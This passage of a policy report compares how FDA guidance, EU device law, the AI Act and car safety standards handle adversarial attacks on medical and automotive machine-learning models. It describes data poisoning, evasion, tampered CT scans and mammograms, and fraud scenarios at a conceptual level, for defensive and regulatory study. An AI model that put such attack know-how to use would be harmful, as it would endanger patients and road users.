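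The FDA accepts that neither past data nor modelling can give the likelihood of a security incident. It recommends a separate security risk assessment based on exploitability, meaning how easily an attacker could use a weakness. For an attack that hides a stroke, the engineers would ask whether the attacker needs access to the network, a copy of the model or the scanner's secret key. If they cannot tell, they can assume the worst case and add protections. The submission should also explain how security risks pass into the safety file. This is a sensible way to stop the safety and security teams from each leaving adversarial examples to the other, provided that the security team has listed them.

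AAMI's newer report, CR515:2025, covers security threats specific to machine learning in medical devices and should help with that list. It describes 15 types of threat across the life of a model, according to *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*, an article by regulatory specialists at the law firm Hogan Lovells. These include poisoned data or parameters, adversarial evasion, attacks that recover training data, tampering with a model's output, and compromised machine learning libraries. The report supplements SW96, AAMI's general standard for security risk management, with advice on threat modelling and on tying each threat to patient harm. FDA has also recognised CR515.

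### Seven threats and two minimum tests

The FDA's AI draft has its own list of seven threats. Two of them, data poisoning and model evasion, are the attacks that matter most for robustness. Another two threaten confidentiality, either by copying a model or inferring its details, or by leaking training or patient data. The other three are overfitting, bias and performance drift. Engineers usually think of these as natural failings, but the draft describes how an attacker could cause them on purpose, for instance by shifting input data slightly over time.

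In the draft, the FDA asks the manufacturer to explain how its security testing, including at least fuzz testing and penetration testing, is appropriate to the model's risks. It also asks for the AI-specific parts of the threat model and risk assessment, and for descriptions of how security affects the device's AI functions in use and how data leaks are controlled.

In fuzz testing, engineers feed a program malformed or unexpected inputs to test how it handles them. For the stroke detector, they might send a scan with missing slices, a header that gives a negative image width, or a file that ends halfway. This finds crashes and memory errors, but an adversarial scan is a well-formed file that causes neither. Random changes to the pixel values would also rarely produce an adversarial scan.

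Penetration testers try to break into the product as an attacker would. They could also attack the model, but only if the manufacturer includes it in their assignment. FDA recommends that their report describe the testers' independence and expertise, the scope and duration of the work, the methods and the findings. A reviewer can therefore see whether anyone tried to fool the model and, if not, ask why. The guidance's list of tests includes code analysis and scans for known vulnerabilities, but nothing specific to machine learning components.

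In its draft, the FDA suggests that manufacturers "consider" two defences against evasion: strict input checks and adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training data. Adversarial training usually somewhat reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs, and the FDA asks manufacturers to explain how they manage that trade-off. Against poisoning, it suggests authenticating and cleaning the data, looking for anomalies, and using cryptographic hashes. A hash shows whether anyone has changed a file, but not whether the data was already poisoned when the manufacturer received it.

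A manufacturer could satisfy the wording of the draft with a fuzz test, an ordinary penetration test and a paragraph explaining why they suffice. Whether the FDA would accept that depends on the reviewer and the product's risk.

### Clinical validation

Clinical performance does have pass marks, which the manufacturer normally proposes. The FDA asks manufacturers to set success criteria before the study, keep test data from the developers, report results with confidence intervals, and give separate figures for groups such as women, older patients and each brand of scanner. For software that assists a doctor, it may also ask how doctors perform with and without the software.

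The AI draft illustrates this with an invented product that screens heart recordings for "Disease X". The study uses records from 25,000 patients in five health systems. To pass, the software must detect at least 75% of sick patients and at least 50% of its positive results must be correct, as measured by the lower end of each 95% confidence interval. It meets both requirements, detecting 84% of sick patients (interval 82.9% to 85%), with 55.3% of its positive results correct (interval 54.1% to 56.4%).

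An attacker could still defeat a model with results like these, as Finlayson and colleagues did with their chest X-ray model. The draft does not ask manufacturers to set a threshold for performance under attack.

Where the risk warrants it, the FDA asks for tests of robustness to reasonably foreseeable changes in inputs and conditions of use. For the stroke detector, this would naturally mean new scanners, thicker image slices and patients who move. A reviewer who also wanted attack tests could combine this request with the FDA cybersecurity guidance, which counts exploitation of known vulnerabilities among the reasonably foreseeable ways a device can fail. Researchers have published attacks on image classifiers for over a decade, so these could count as known vulnerabilities. This reading is reasonable, but the FDA has not stated it explicitly.

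### Labelling and monitoring

Manufacturers use the label to pass some security work to the hospital. FDA suggests that the label describe the necessary firewall and network settings, list the ports the product uses, explain how to install updates, and give the date when security support ends. It also recommends passing a risk to users only when the manufacturer knows the risk, has assessed it and has communicated it properly. A manufacturer that has never attacked its own model cannot meet that condition for evasion attacks, because it has no assessment to communicate.

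The AI draft recommends that manufacturers monitor devices after sale for changes in patients, input data and accuracy. FDA generally does not require a monitoring plan for a 510(k) unless the rules for that type of device include one, but it can require one through De Novo or premarket approval. This monitoring compares averages over weeks or months, so it could reveal an attacker who slowly shifts a hospital's data, but one altered scan among thousands would not noticeably move the average. The security logs that FDA recommends record events such as failed logins and changed settings, and an authorised employee might alter a scan without causing either.

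### Changing the model after clearance

A manufacturer that wants to retrain the stroke detector every year can submit an optional predetermined change control plan. FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the changes it covers without a new application each time. FDA first finalised its guidance on such plans for AI devices on 4 December 2024, according to King & Spalding's *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance*. Yoo (2025), in *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP*, dates the current edition to 18 August 2025.

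A plan describes each intended change and how the manufacturer will make and test it, and assesses the benefits and risks. For the stroke detector, it might allow retraining on scans from additional hospitals or support for a new scanner. It could not allow the product to become a tumour detector, because that would be a new intended use. The guidance includes a flowchart and worked examples to show when a change still needs a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

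After each retraining, the manufacturer repeats the tests in its plan. There is no standard list of tests. The manufacturer states in the plan which data, measures and acceptance criteria it will use for each change, and it should not release a version that fails to meet those criteria. Attack tests are repeated only if the plan includes them, so a manufacturer whose plan covers only sensitivity and false alarms does not repeat them.

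Retraining can change nearly every parameter in a network, so robust accuracy measured on last year's version is weak evidence about this year's, even if both versions are equally accurate on ordinary scans. A proof from a verification tool covers only one exact set of parameters, so it does not apply to the retrained version.

When a change needs a new submission, the FDA cybersecurity guidance asks for less security documentation if the change is unlikely to affect cybersecurity. One of its examples is a change to an algorithm that leaves the architecture, software structure and connectivity alone. Retraining fits that description. The manufacturer can then refer to its earlier vulnerability plan, state whether critical vulnerabilities exist and how it fixed any, and supply a component list, instead of filing full security documentation. FDA may have had conventional software in mind, where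 a new dose formula, for example, seldom creates a vulnerability. But the AI draft treats evasion as a cybersecurity risk, which implies that a retrained model needs new security tests. FDA should resolve this conflict if it finalises the draft.

### What reviewers ask in practice

The FDA already seems to be using some of the draft's ideas. Lawyers at Hogan Lovells report a "dramatic increase" in the agency's cybersecurity questions about AI devices since the draft and CR515 appeared, such as questions about data management, data poisoning and access to personal data. They say the depth of the questions often surprises companies, including some whose products have a single USB port and no internet connection, and others whose earlier products drew no security questions.

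The lawyers' account is plausible. The point about USB ports follows directly from FDA's reading of section 524B, and reviewers can ask about threats to a device's safety without a final AI guidance. But the lawyers give no count of submissions or questions, and a firm that advises device makers has a commercial interest in telling them that the rules are getting tougher. Blue Goat Cyber, which has a similar interest, also tells manufacturers to expect to address poisoning, evasion and model inversion, though it acknowledges that the draft is not a current requirement.

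None of Hogan Lovells' examples concerns evasion. This may be chance, but questions about data are also easier to answer. A manufacturer can document where its scans came from and who could edit them. To answer a question about evasion, it would need to choose an attack, a disturbance size and an acceptable result, and the FDA gives no figure to aim for.

### What the public summaries disclose

For most authorisations, the public gets a summary of the submission. A 510(k) summary must be detailed enough to explain why FDA found the product substantially equivalent. Researchers have used these summaries to count what manufacturers disclose about their tests.

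*How medical AI devices are evaluated* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2021) examined the public documents for 130 AI devices. For 126 of them, the documents reported only retrospective studies, in which the manufacturer tested the software on data collected earlier. The documents for 93 devices reported no evaluation at more than one site, and those for 59 gave no sample size. Only 17 mentioned performance in demographic subgroups. *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan, Adewale and colleagues, 2024) covered 692 devices and found that 3.6% of the summaries reported patients' race or ethnicity and 46.1% gave detailed performance results.

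Neither study published a count of summaries that mention adversarial testing, so they do not establish how many do, if any. They do show that many summaries leave out basic facts about accuracy studies that the manufacturer must have known, so the absence of attack results from a summary does not mean that nobody ran an attack.

FDA's draft guidance on AI lists what the agency wants in a device's public summary: how the device uses AI, the class of model, the training and test data, the statistical confidence of its predictions, and plans for updates. The list does not include security tests or robustness. The sample summary for the Disease X product has one sentence on cybersecurity, which confirms that the manufacturer did the testing and supplied the documents FDA recommends. Readers cannot tell from that sentence whether the manufacturer ever attacked its own model.

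The sample also has a heading for the model's risks, with cybersecurity among the suggested topics. The text under that heading covers bias, unsupported patients or equipment, and overreliance on the output, but does not mention an attacker.

A manufacturer could add one sentence to its public summary giving the kind of attack it tried, the largest disturbance it allowed and the resulting accuracy. This would tell the public a good deal without helping attackers much. Hospitals could then compare products on robustness, as they already can on sensitivity when the summary reports it.

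### Attacks on medical images, and who would bother

Researchers have also tested attacks that go beyond faint pixel changes. For *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety under attacks of adversarial images* (2021), Zhou, Zuley and colleagues trained a generative network to add signs of cancer to mammograms or remove them. The altered images changed a diagnostic model's answer in 69.1% of the cases it had originally classified correctly. When five breast radiologists tried to spot the fakes, their individual detection rates ranged from 29% to 71%.

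*CT-GAN* (Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues, 2019) describes software that added or removed lung tumours in three-dimensional CT scans. Radiologists who did not know about the tampering misdiagnosed nearly all of the altered scans. To test whether an attacker could get at real scans, the researchers planted a small computer in a hospital's radiology network, with the hospital's permission, and intercepted images on their way from the scanner. This supports FDA's advice to assume a hostile network. It also shows the value of signing images at the scanner, which would expose any later alteration, however convincing.

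These experiments show that an attack is possible, but not why anyone would carry it out. Finlayson and colleagues stressed financial motives. A doctor who is paid for each procedure has a reason to mislead an insurer's model, as in their example of a dermatologist who adds noise to a photograph of a harmless mole.

A dishonest dermatologist has easier options than adding adversarial noise to a photograph. They could send a photograph of another patient's melanoma or describe an examination that never took place, and neither requires any knowledge of machine learning. A swapped photograph also deceives both people and models, whereas an auditor who opens the adversarial one sees that the mole billed for removal is harmless.

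Finlayson and colleagues' scenario is more convincing where it is hard to substitute a different photograph and no person reviews the image. An insurer might compare each photograph with earlier ones of the same patient, or require an app that takes the picture and sends it directly. Noise that leaves the patient's own skin recognisable could pass those checks. Once somebody has packaged the attack as software, a fraudster can repeat it easily without understanding it. But this argument depends on how insurers might work, and it includes no estimate of how often such fraud would occur.

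People who want to disrupt a hospital or extort money from it are more likely than fraudsters to attack the stroke detector, since nobody gets paid for a missed stroke. Like fraudsters, these attackers have simpler methods than fooling a model. The incidents that the FDA cites to justify its guidance include two in which attackers locked computers: the WannaCry ransomware, which affected hospitals and devices around the world, and a 2020 ransomware attack that forced a German hospital to divert patients.

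A manufacturer can reasonably use this history to rank ransomware above evasion in its risk file, but it has less reason to leave evasion out. Staff notice an encrypted server at once and can switch to reading scans by hand, whereas they may not notice a model that fails to flag selected patients. In the stroke detector's case, a radiologist still reads every scan, which limits the harm. A manufacturer that later seeks approval to remove the radiologist would need new evidence about what an attacker could do.

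## European device approval and the AI Act

To sell the stroke detector in the European Union, its manufacturer would have a notified body assess it under the Medical Device Regulation (MDR). The MDR does not mention adversarial examples, but the EU's AI Act mentions them in a duty that will apply to new medical devices from August 2028. The Act sets no minimum level of robustness.

### How a notified body assesses a device

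The MDR sorts devices into classes from I to III. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment is normally in class IIa or higher, and in class III if a wrong decision could cause death or irreversible harm. A missed stroke could cause either, although the manufacturer might argue for a lower class because a radiologist still reads every scan.

The notified body audits the quality system and checks whether the technical documentation shows that the device meets the MDR's general safety and performance requirements. It can ask for further tests. The two requirements most relevant to hostile inputs are that the manufacturer must reduce risks as far as possible and must develop software according to the state of the art, including in information security. Both are broad enough to cover evasion attacks, but neither mentions them, so much depends on what the notified body asks.

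Team-NB and IG-NB's *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Devices* (2024) is a list of such questions. Team-NB is the European association of notified bodies for medical devices, and IG-NB is an alliance of the German ones. Their list is not mandatory, and they left the AI Act's requirements for a later revision.

Team-NB and IG-NB begin their questions on AI security by warning that attacks on AI usually exploit weaknesses inherent in the algorithms, which are difficult or impossible for developers to fix. They then ask whether the manufacturer has identified risks such as poisoning, evasion and model extraction, searched public sources for known threats, assessed the risks and defined measures against them. They also ask whether the manufacturer has hardened its algorithms against adversarial attacks and whether its risk assessment covers the whole supply chain, including cloud services.

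A manufacturer could truthfully answer yes to all of these without having attacked its own model. The security questions don't specify an attack method, disturbance size or pass mark. Team-NB and IG-NB cite only the MDR's general duties to make devices safe and control risks as the legal basis for the question on hardening. A notified body that found the hardening too weak would have to base its objection on those duties.

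Other questions deal with natural disturbances and misuse. The manufacturer should be able to explain how the software behaves when an input does not meet its specification, and what could go wrong with a different patient population. Good answers provide little evidence about attacks, because an attacker's altered scan can meet the specification. A more useful question is whether the clinical benefit outweighs any risks that AI adds compared with conventional methods. A manufacturer answering it seriously should count the model's weakness to evasion among those risks.

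The notified-body associations Team-NB and IG-NB do not consider a device certifiable if its model keeps learning in use, unless the manufacturer keeps the device within the limits of the original validation. They argue that manufacturers struggle to prove that a changing model still conforms. The policy also makes it harder for an attacker to poison a device through the data it receives in hospitals.

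Outsiders know very little about how manufacturers answer, because the MDR requires a public summary only for implantable and class III devices.

### Article 15 of the AI Act

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies alongside the MDR to medical devices that use AI. A device is "high-risk" under the Act if the AI is the device itself or a safety component of it, and if a notified body has to assess the device. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle.

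The AI Act covers robustness and cybersecurity in separate paragraphs. The robustness paragraph requires a system to be resilient to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, especially those that arise when it interacts with people or other systems. Backup and fail-safe plans are one permitted way to achieve this.

Under the cybersecurity paragraph, a system must resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, the provider (the Act's word for the manufacturer) must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control these attacks and weaknesses:

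- data poisoning
- model poisoning, which means tampering with pre-trained components
- adversarial examples or model evasion
- confidentiality attacks
- model flaws

The AI Act covers adversarial robustness under cybersecurity and uses "robustness" to mean resilience to accidental disturbances. A provider who files excellent results for blurred and noisy scans has therefore addressed the Act's robustness requirement but not its cybersecurity requirement.

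Article 13 of the AI Act also requires the instructions for use to state the level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity against which the provider tested the system, information that hospitals may find useful. The FDA's draft guidance on AI has no equivalent provision for reporting results under attack.

The Act reaches aircraft only through aviation law, and it has separate duties for general-purpose models.

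### Why lawyers find the two duties unclear

Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, criticise Article 15 for leaving important terms undefined. The Act does not explain what "consistent" performance is, how long a "lifecycle" lasts, or how accuracy relates to robustness and cybersecurity. For example, Article 15 gives no basis for choosing between a model whose accuracy falls from 95% to 85% under attack and one that stays at 80%. The first is more accurate even under attack, but its performance is less consistent.

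Nolte and colleagues also point out that the duty applies to whole AI systems, whereas machine learning researchers mostly study models. This difference could help manufacturers, because a stroke detector that accepts only signed images and has a radiologist read every scan may be acceptably secure as a system even if PGD attacks always fool its model.

The boundary between robustness and cybersecurity causes further problems. The EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019 covers both accidental and deliberate threats, but the AI Act moves accidental ones to robustness. A certificate under the Cybersecurity Act still counts as proof of cybersecurity under Article 15, as far as it covers the same requirements. Providers therefore have to use two laws together that give "cybersecurity" different scopes. In a hospital, it may also be unclear whether an odd pattern in a scan comes from a failing detector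 or an attacker.

Neither paragraph clearly covers the dishonest dermatologist who adds noise to a photograph. She acts deliberately, so this is not an error or a fault. But she is a user authorised to submit photographs, so it is doubtful that she counts as an "unauthorised third party". However, the cybersecurity paragraph lists adversarial examples among the attacks without specifying who makes them, and a regulator could rely on that to include her.

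Technical standards are supposed to settle such questions. The European Commission asks the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to turn the Act's general requirements into detailed ones. Once the Commission lists the result in the EU's Official Journal, it becomes a harmonised standard, and systems that follow it are presumed to meet the requirements it covers. CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026. By then they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and were still developing the others.

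### The draft cybersecurity standard

CEN-CENELEC's draft standard prEN 18282, *Artificial intelligence*, matters most for adversarial examples and is meant to support the cybersecurity paragraph of Article 15. It covers only threats specific to AI and leaves ordinary network and software security to other standards. National standards bodies received it for comment on 7 May 2026, more than eight months after the due date. The text can change until publication, which is planned for 12 January 2027, and the standard gives no presumption of conformity until the Commission lists it.

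A provider who follows the draft works out the circumstances in which its system operates, identifies vulnerabilities and threats, decides which risks are relevant, and chooses measures. The draft groups the measures under five verbs from the Act, with separate clauses on how to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control evasion attacks. It groups the measures for data poisoning, model poisoning, confidentiality attacks and model flaws in the same way.

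For adversarial tests, the draft also requires the provider to identify the relevant attacks, design and run the tests, and address how much the attacker knows. These requirements are more specific than anything in the notified bodies' questionnaire, and a reviewer could use them to reject a test that assumed, without good reason, that the attacker knew little.

CEN-CENELEC define an adversarial example as an input with a "small perturbation", which seems to leave out a large visible patch on an X-ray. Their definition of model evasion has no size limit, so it would include the patch.

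The scope and principles of the draft set no maximum disturbance or minimum robust accuracy. They do include a commitment to "objective criteria" for judging whether a measure is adequate, and the draft has a clause on acceptance criteria. But that clause covers every type of attack and every high-risk system, from CV-sorting software to surgical robots, in less than a page, so it probably explains how providers should set their own limits rather than setting one for them. Providers may also use another measure in place of a technique that is not reasonably attainable, if they justify this in the technical documentation.

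### When the duties begin

Article 15 was due to apply to medical devices from 2 August 2027. The EU has since postponed it by a year, partly because the standards were late. According to the Council of the EU (2026), it approved the change on 29 June 2026, after Parliament had adopted its position on 16 June. The official text is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July. It sets these dates:

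| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the Commission to specify where product laws such as the MDR can replace duties under the Act |
| 2 December 2027 | Article 15 applies to listed high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring |
| 28 January 2028 | Deadline for notified bodies under the MDR that assess high-risk AI to apply for designation under the Act |
| 2 August 2028 | Article 15 applies to medical devices |
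| 2 August 2030 | Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply |

The amending law removes machinery from the products to which the Act applies directly, but medical devices remain. Device makers will not need a second assessment, because the notified body will check the Act's requirements as part of the MDR procedure.

In that assessment, notified bodies will be able to get full access to the training and test data where relevant, and will have to run their own tests, as appropriate, if the provider's tests do not satisfy them. As a last resort, they can demand access to the trained model and its parameters. With that access, a notified body could run PGD attacks itself instead of relying on the manufacturer's account, if it has staff who know how.

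Two provisions that reduce duplication may do little for device makers on adversarial robustness. The Commission can limit duties under the AI Act where the MDR gives equal or better protection, but the MDR has no equivalent to Article 15's list of attacks. A system that meets the requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, but that law does not apply to devices covered by the MDR.

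If a manufacturer lawfully sells one unit of a model before 2 August 2028, it can keep selling that model without meeting Article 15 until it significantly changes the design. Makers of systems for public authorities must comply by 2030, which could affect sales to some public hospitals. The rule gives other manufacturers a reason to leave old models vulnerable to adversarial examples, because retraining a model to resist them could trigger the full set of duties.

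Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and argues that the EU has only gained time. She objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, but those who think it demands too little on robustness could also call the changes cosmetic, because the amending law does not change the wording of Article 15.

### An audit that includes attacks

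Some certification companies already audit machine learning systems without waiting for the standards. *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025) describes the catalogue that TÜV AUSTRIA, a testing and certification company, uses for these audits. The company developed it with Johannes Kepler University Linz and later also with a software research centre in Hagenberg. The scheme is not accredited, and it is not the assessment that the AI Act requires.

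The auditor works through 13 sections that follow a system's life cycle, from its purpose and risks through data collection, training and testing to monitoring and failure handling. Further parts cover secure software development, ethics and data privacy. The audit centres on a statistical test, for which the developer needs a precise definition of where the system will be used, minimum performance requirements based on risk, and an independent sample of test data.

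The definition must include a written sampling plan, detailed enough for a third party to draw a new sample and repeat the test. Schweighofer and colleagues show why with a model that looks for scratches on metal parts, 80% of them blue and 20% red. On a simple random sample, the model can score 80% while misjudging every red part. If the sample contains equal numbers of each colour, a score of 80% means the model is right on at least 60% of the red parts. The same choice arises for the stroke detector with common and rare scanner types.

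The sample must also be large enough. Suppose the requirement is 90% accuracy and the model gets 94% of the test cases right. With 100 cases, a model that was only 90% accurate would do at least this well 11.7% of the time, which is above the usual 5% limit. With 200 cases the figure is 3.2%, and the model passes.

For natural disturbances, the developer has to describe the kinds of unfamiliar input the system might receive, collect test data for each kind and measure how reliably the system detects it. The auditor also checks what the system does after it detects unfamiliar input.

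For adversarial examples, the auditor requires an assessment of possible attacks, including a meaningful way to measure the size of a disturbance, and an assessment of possible defences. The model must also be tested against state-of-the-art attacks suited to its type and use. If the developer has added a defence, the assessment must show how much robustness it adds. These requirements are much stricter than the notified bodies' question about hardening, because meeting them requires attacking the model.

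The catalogue has no general pass mark for these attacks. A developer can include robust accuracy among its minimum requirements, and the statistical test would then also apply to it. If 188 of 200 sampled scans survived an attack, the developer could claim with the usual confidence that more than 90% of scans in the defined domain would survive it, though the claim would not cover stronger attacks.

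Schweighofer and colleagues also list mistakes the auditors typically found, which gives a rare view of what developers present. Some developers had not considered that users might manipulate the system. Others had put images from the same video into both the training and test data, or had used filters to imitate operating conditions instead of collecting real images. The list does not show how common each mistake was.

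TÜV AUSTRIA does not yet include data poisoning in its adversarial assessment but plans to add it. The auditor checks where the training data came from and who labelled it, but a well-documented dataset can still contain a backdoor.

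## Car standards: ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600

ISO has separate car standards for dangers with different causes: a broken sensor, a working camera that cannot see through fog, and a person who tries to deceive the camera. ISO/PAS 8800 extends two of these standards to AI, and UL 4600 sets out how to argue that a whole self-driving vehicle is safe. All of these documents are voluntary, and binding vehicle rules are separate.

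### How four ISO documents divide the work

ISO 26262 covers faults in electrical and electronic systems, such as a failed chip or a software bug. For each hazard, engineers rate how badly it could hurt someone (severity, S0 to S3), how often the situation arises (exposure, E1 to E4) and how hard it would be to avoid the harm (controllability, C0 to C3). *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the table that turns these ratings into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which sets how rigorously engineers must work. If no rating is zero, adding the three numbers gives the same result as the table. A total of 10 means ASIL D (the strictest level), 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. Anything lower needs only ordinary quality management.

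ISO 21448 covers harm that happens without a fault. For example, low sun can dazzle a working camera, and the car may hit somebody even though the model runs as trained. Engineers look for triggering conditions like this one, weaknesses in the sensors, model or specification, and ways drivers might foreseeably misuse the system.

A component with no ASIL can still need risk assessment under ISO 21448. Abbaspour and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm analysed a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. They rated the risk of it wrongly becoming available on a nearby ordinary road as S2 for severity, E2 for exposure and C2 for controllability. The total of 6 is too low for an ASIL, but the scenario still needs further risk assessment under ISO 21448 because its severity and controllability ratings are both above zero.

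ISO/SAE 21434, which ISO and the engineering society SAE published in August 2021, covers attacks on vehicles. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (Abouelnaga and Jakobs, 2023) summarises its central method, threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA). Engineers list what needs protection, describe how someone might attack it, and rate the impact and feasibility of each attack. They then decide whether to reduce, avoid, share or accept the risk.

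The newest of the four is ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), usually called ISO/PAS 8800. PAS stands for "publicly available specification", a form ISO uses to publish guidance before a full standard is ready. The document adapts ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI elements and leaves vehicle-level hazard analysis to those two standards. ISO has already begun to replace it with a series of full standards, and registered the first part, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* (2026), on 7 October 2026.

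| Document | Cause of harm | Example for a pedestrian detector |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Fault | A failing memory chip corrupts the camera image |
| ISO 21448 | Performance limit without a fault | Low sun hides a pedestrian |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Attack | A pattern printed on a coat hides the wearer |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Error in an AI element, through a fault or a performance limit | The training images included few people with umbrellas |

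Adversarial examples belong mainly to ISO/SAE 21434, because ISO 21448 leaves attacks to that standard. ISO/PAS 8800 does little to connect safety work with cybersecurity work. Its introduction lists five related publications, and ISO/SAE 21434 is not among them. No heading in its table of contents mentions attackers or cybersecurity. The closest is "robust learning", which is among the training measures in an annex of the final draft. The annex is informative, so it contains no requirements.

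*Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) compares nine standards and laws, including all four of these, and concludes that they do not fully cover the weaknesses of neural networks. It rates ISO/PAS 8800 as the most comprehensive on machine learning. The paper notes that the standard recommends redundancy, robustness testing and more varied training data, but a supplier could do all three without considering an attacker.

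### From a hazard to a limit on missed pedestrians

Work under ISO/PAS 8800 starts with safety requirements that the vehicle's engineers have assigned to the AI element. The AI team defines the input space, meaning the road conditions the element will face and the format of the sensor data, then refines the requirements until they are specific enough to test. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) restates what a company must do to claim conformity. Each refined requirement must trace back to an assigned requirement, an assumption, a critical scenario or a known cause of error, and the team must justify it. If the element meets a requirement in only part of the input space, the team must tell the vehicle's engineers.

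Hawkins, who sits on the British committee that follows this ISO work, illustrates the process with stop signs. Engineers first decide how many signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles. They then use the number of signs the car will pass to work out the acceptable chance of missing any one sign. The camera captures each sign in many frames, so they also set a limit for single frames. In his example, the model must detect a stop sign in 95% of frames where one is within 80 metres on the car's path, and locate it to within 1.2 metres of its true position.

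The same steps apply to a pedestrian detector in a driverless taxi, using invented numbers. The hazard is that the taxi fails to brake for a person in its path. The injury could be fatal (S3), people often cross city streets (E4) and there is no driver to step in (C3), so a fault that caused this would call for ASIL D. That rating governs how carefully engineers build the hardware and software, but it does not limit how many pedestrians a fault-free model may miss.

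For that, the company sets a target of at most one failure to brake per 100 million kilometres. If somebody steps into the taxi's path every 10 kilometres, the target allows one failure in 10 million encounters. If the taxi also has lidar and radar, which together catch all but one in 10,000 of the people the camera misses, the camera-based detector can miss one person in 1,000 and the taxi will still meet the target.

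A limit on missed encounters is safer than a limit on missed frames, because a detector can miss the same person in every frame, for example when the person wears a dark coat. Suppose the camera takes 20 frames of each person before the taxi has to brake, and the taxi brakes if the detector finds the person in at least 10 of them. If misses were independent from frame to frame, the limit for single frames could be loose, since a detector that found people in only 80% of frames would miss about one person in 1,800, comfortably within the encounter limit. But a detector that never detects one person in 100 and always detects the others misses ten times as many people as the encounter limit allows, even though it finds people in 99% of frames. Hawkins's 95% has the same weakness if the company averages over all signs, because a model could pass while never detecting one sign in 20. An encounter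 limit also suits hostile patterns, which stay on a coat from one frame to the next.

ISO/PAS 8800 gives little help with the first step of this calculation. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises ISO for assuming that engineers have already broken the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle down into targets for each component. It says they cannot yet do this for Level 3 cars, which drive themselves but may ask the driver to take over. The taxi example has the same gap. Its result depends mostly on the figure for lidar and radar, so the company would need good evidence that these sensors detect the particular people whom the camera misses.

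### Properties and thresholds

The AI team also derives requirements from safety-related properties such as robustness, reliability and fairness. Abbaspour and colleagues give the example of a module that checks whether a car is on a road within its ODD. They allow its accuracy to fall by less than 1% when the satellite position is off by up to 5 metres, when camera images are blurred or noisy, or in light to moderate rain or fog. Accuracy may differ by no more than 2% between urban, suburban and rural roads, and between wet and dry ones.

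These thresholds are useful because a tester can check them, but they cover only natural disturbances. Someone who broadcasts false satellite signals can shift the apparent position by much more than 5 metres, so a module that passes may still be easy to spoof.

The example also shows how easily one threshold can make another redundant. The module must be right at least 99% of the time and may make no more than one false classification in ten hours. It computes its confidence at least five times a second, or at least 180,000 times in ten hours, so a 1% error rate would mean at least 1,800 errors. The 99% threshold therefore adds nothing unless the ten-hour limit counts only errors that last long enough to affect the car.

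The company then tests whether the thresholds keep the vehicle's overall risk low enough. Abbaspour and colleagues illustrate this with a target of at most one undesired event per million kilometres. If the tests show a higher rate, the engineers tighten the component's requirements. They might have the car ask the driver to take over when the module's confidence falls below 0.85 instead of 0.80.

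### Glare, rain and a dirty lens

For the pedestrian detector, engineers next list conditions that could cause misses. Glare, rain and a dirty lens would be near the top. Suppose tests give these results:

| Condition | Share of encounters | People missed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85% | 0.01% |
| Rain | 10% | 0.4% |
| Glare | 5% | 0.8% |

The detector's average miss rate, weighted by how often each condition occurs, is 0.0885% of people, just within the limit of one in 1,000. But rain and glare account for about nine-tenths of the misses, and the detector is 80 times as likely to miss a person crossing in glare as one crossing in ordinary conditions. The company could set a separate limit for glare or keep the taxi off roads that face a low sun.

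A dirty lens needs a different remedy, because the dirt stays in place and affects every later encounter. Hawkins describes a check that runs before the model and rejects images that are too dark, too noisy or show signs of camera damage. The check can then trigger a safe response by the vehicle. ISO/PAS 8800 requires the developer to define sufficient measures of this kind, in the architecture or the training, and to argue that the combination works.

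By the 3/n rule, showing that a system meets a limit of one miss in 1,000 takes about 3,000 independent encounters without a miss. Recording that many encounters with real pedestrians in glare is hard, so developers also use test tracks and computer-generated scenes. Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025), in *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*, say developers must validate the process that generates synthetic data and compare its results with real data.

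Skoglund and colleagues at RISE, a Swedish research institute, studied how an independent assessor could combine ISO 26262 with ISO/PAS 8800. They applied the standards to a neural network that estimates a car battery's remaining charge from its voltage, current and temperature. If the estimate is too low, the car may overcharge the battery, which can overheat and release gas into the cabin. To test robustness, they fixed one bit in the digital value of one input at 0 or 1 and compared the resulting estimates with those from the original data.

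Errors in the voltage affected the estimates most and errors in the temperature least. With a bit fixed at 0, the temperature data changed more than the other two inputs, so the size of a disturbance poorly predicted its effect. The test provides useful evidence about faulty sensors, but it covered only single stuck bits, not changes that an attacker would choose.

Skoglund and colleagues recommend gradient-based search as one of several suitable tests for AI systems, but they did not use it on the battery model. PGD is a gradient-based search, so a company could run it as part of safety verification without waiting for its security team.

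### A pattern made to hide a pedestrian

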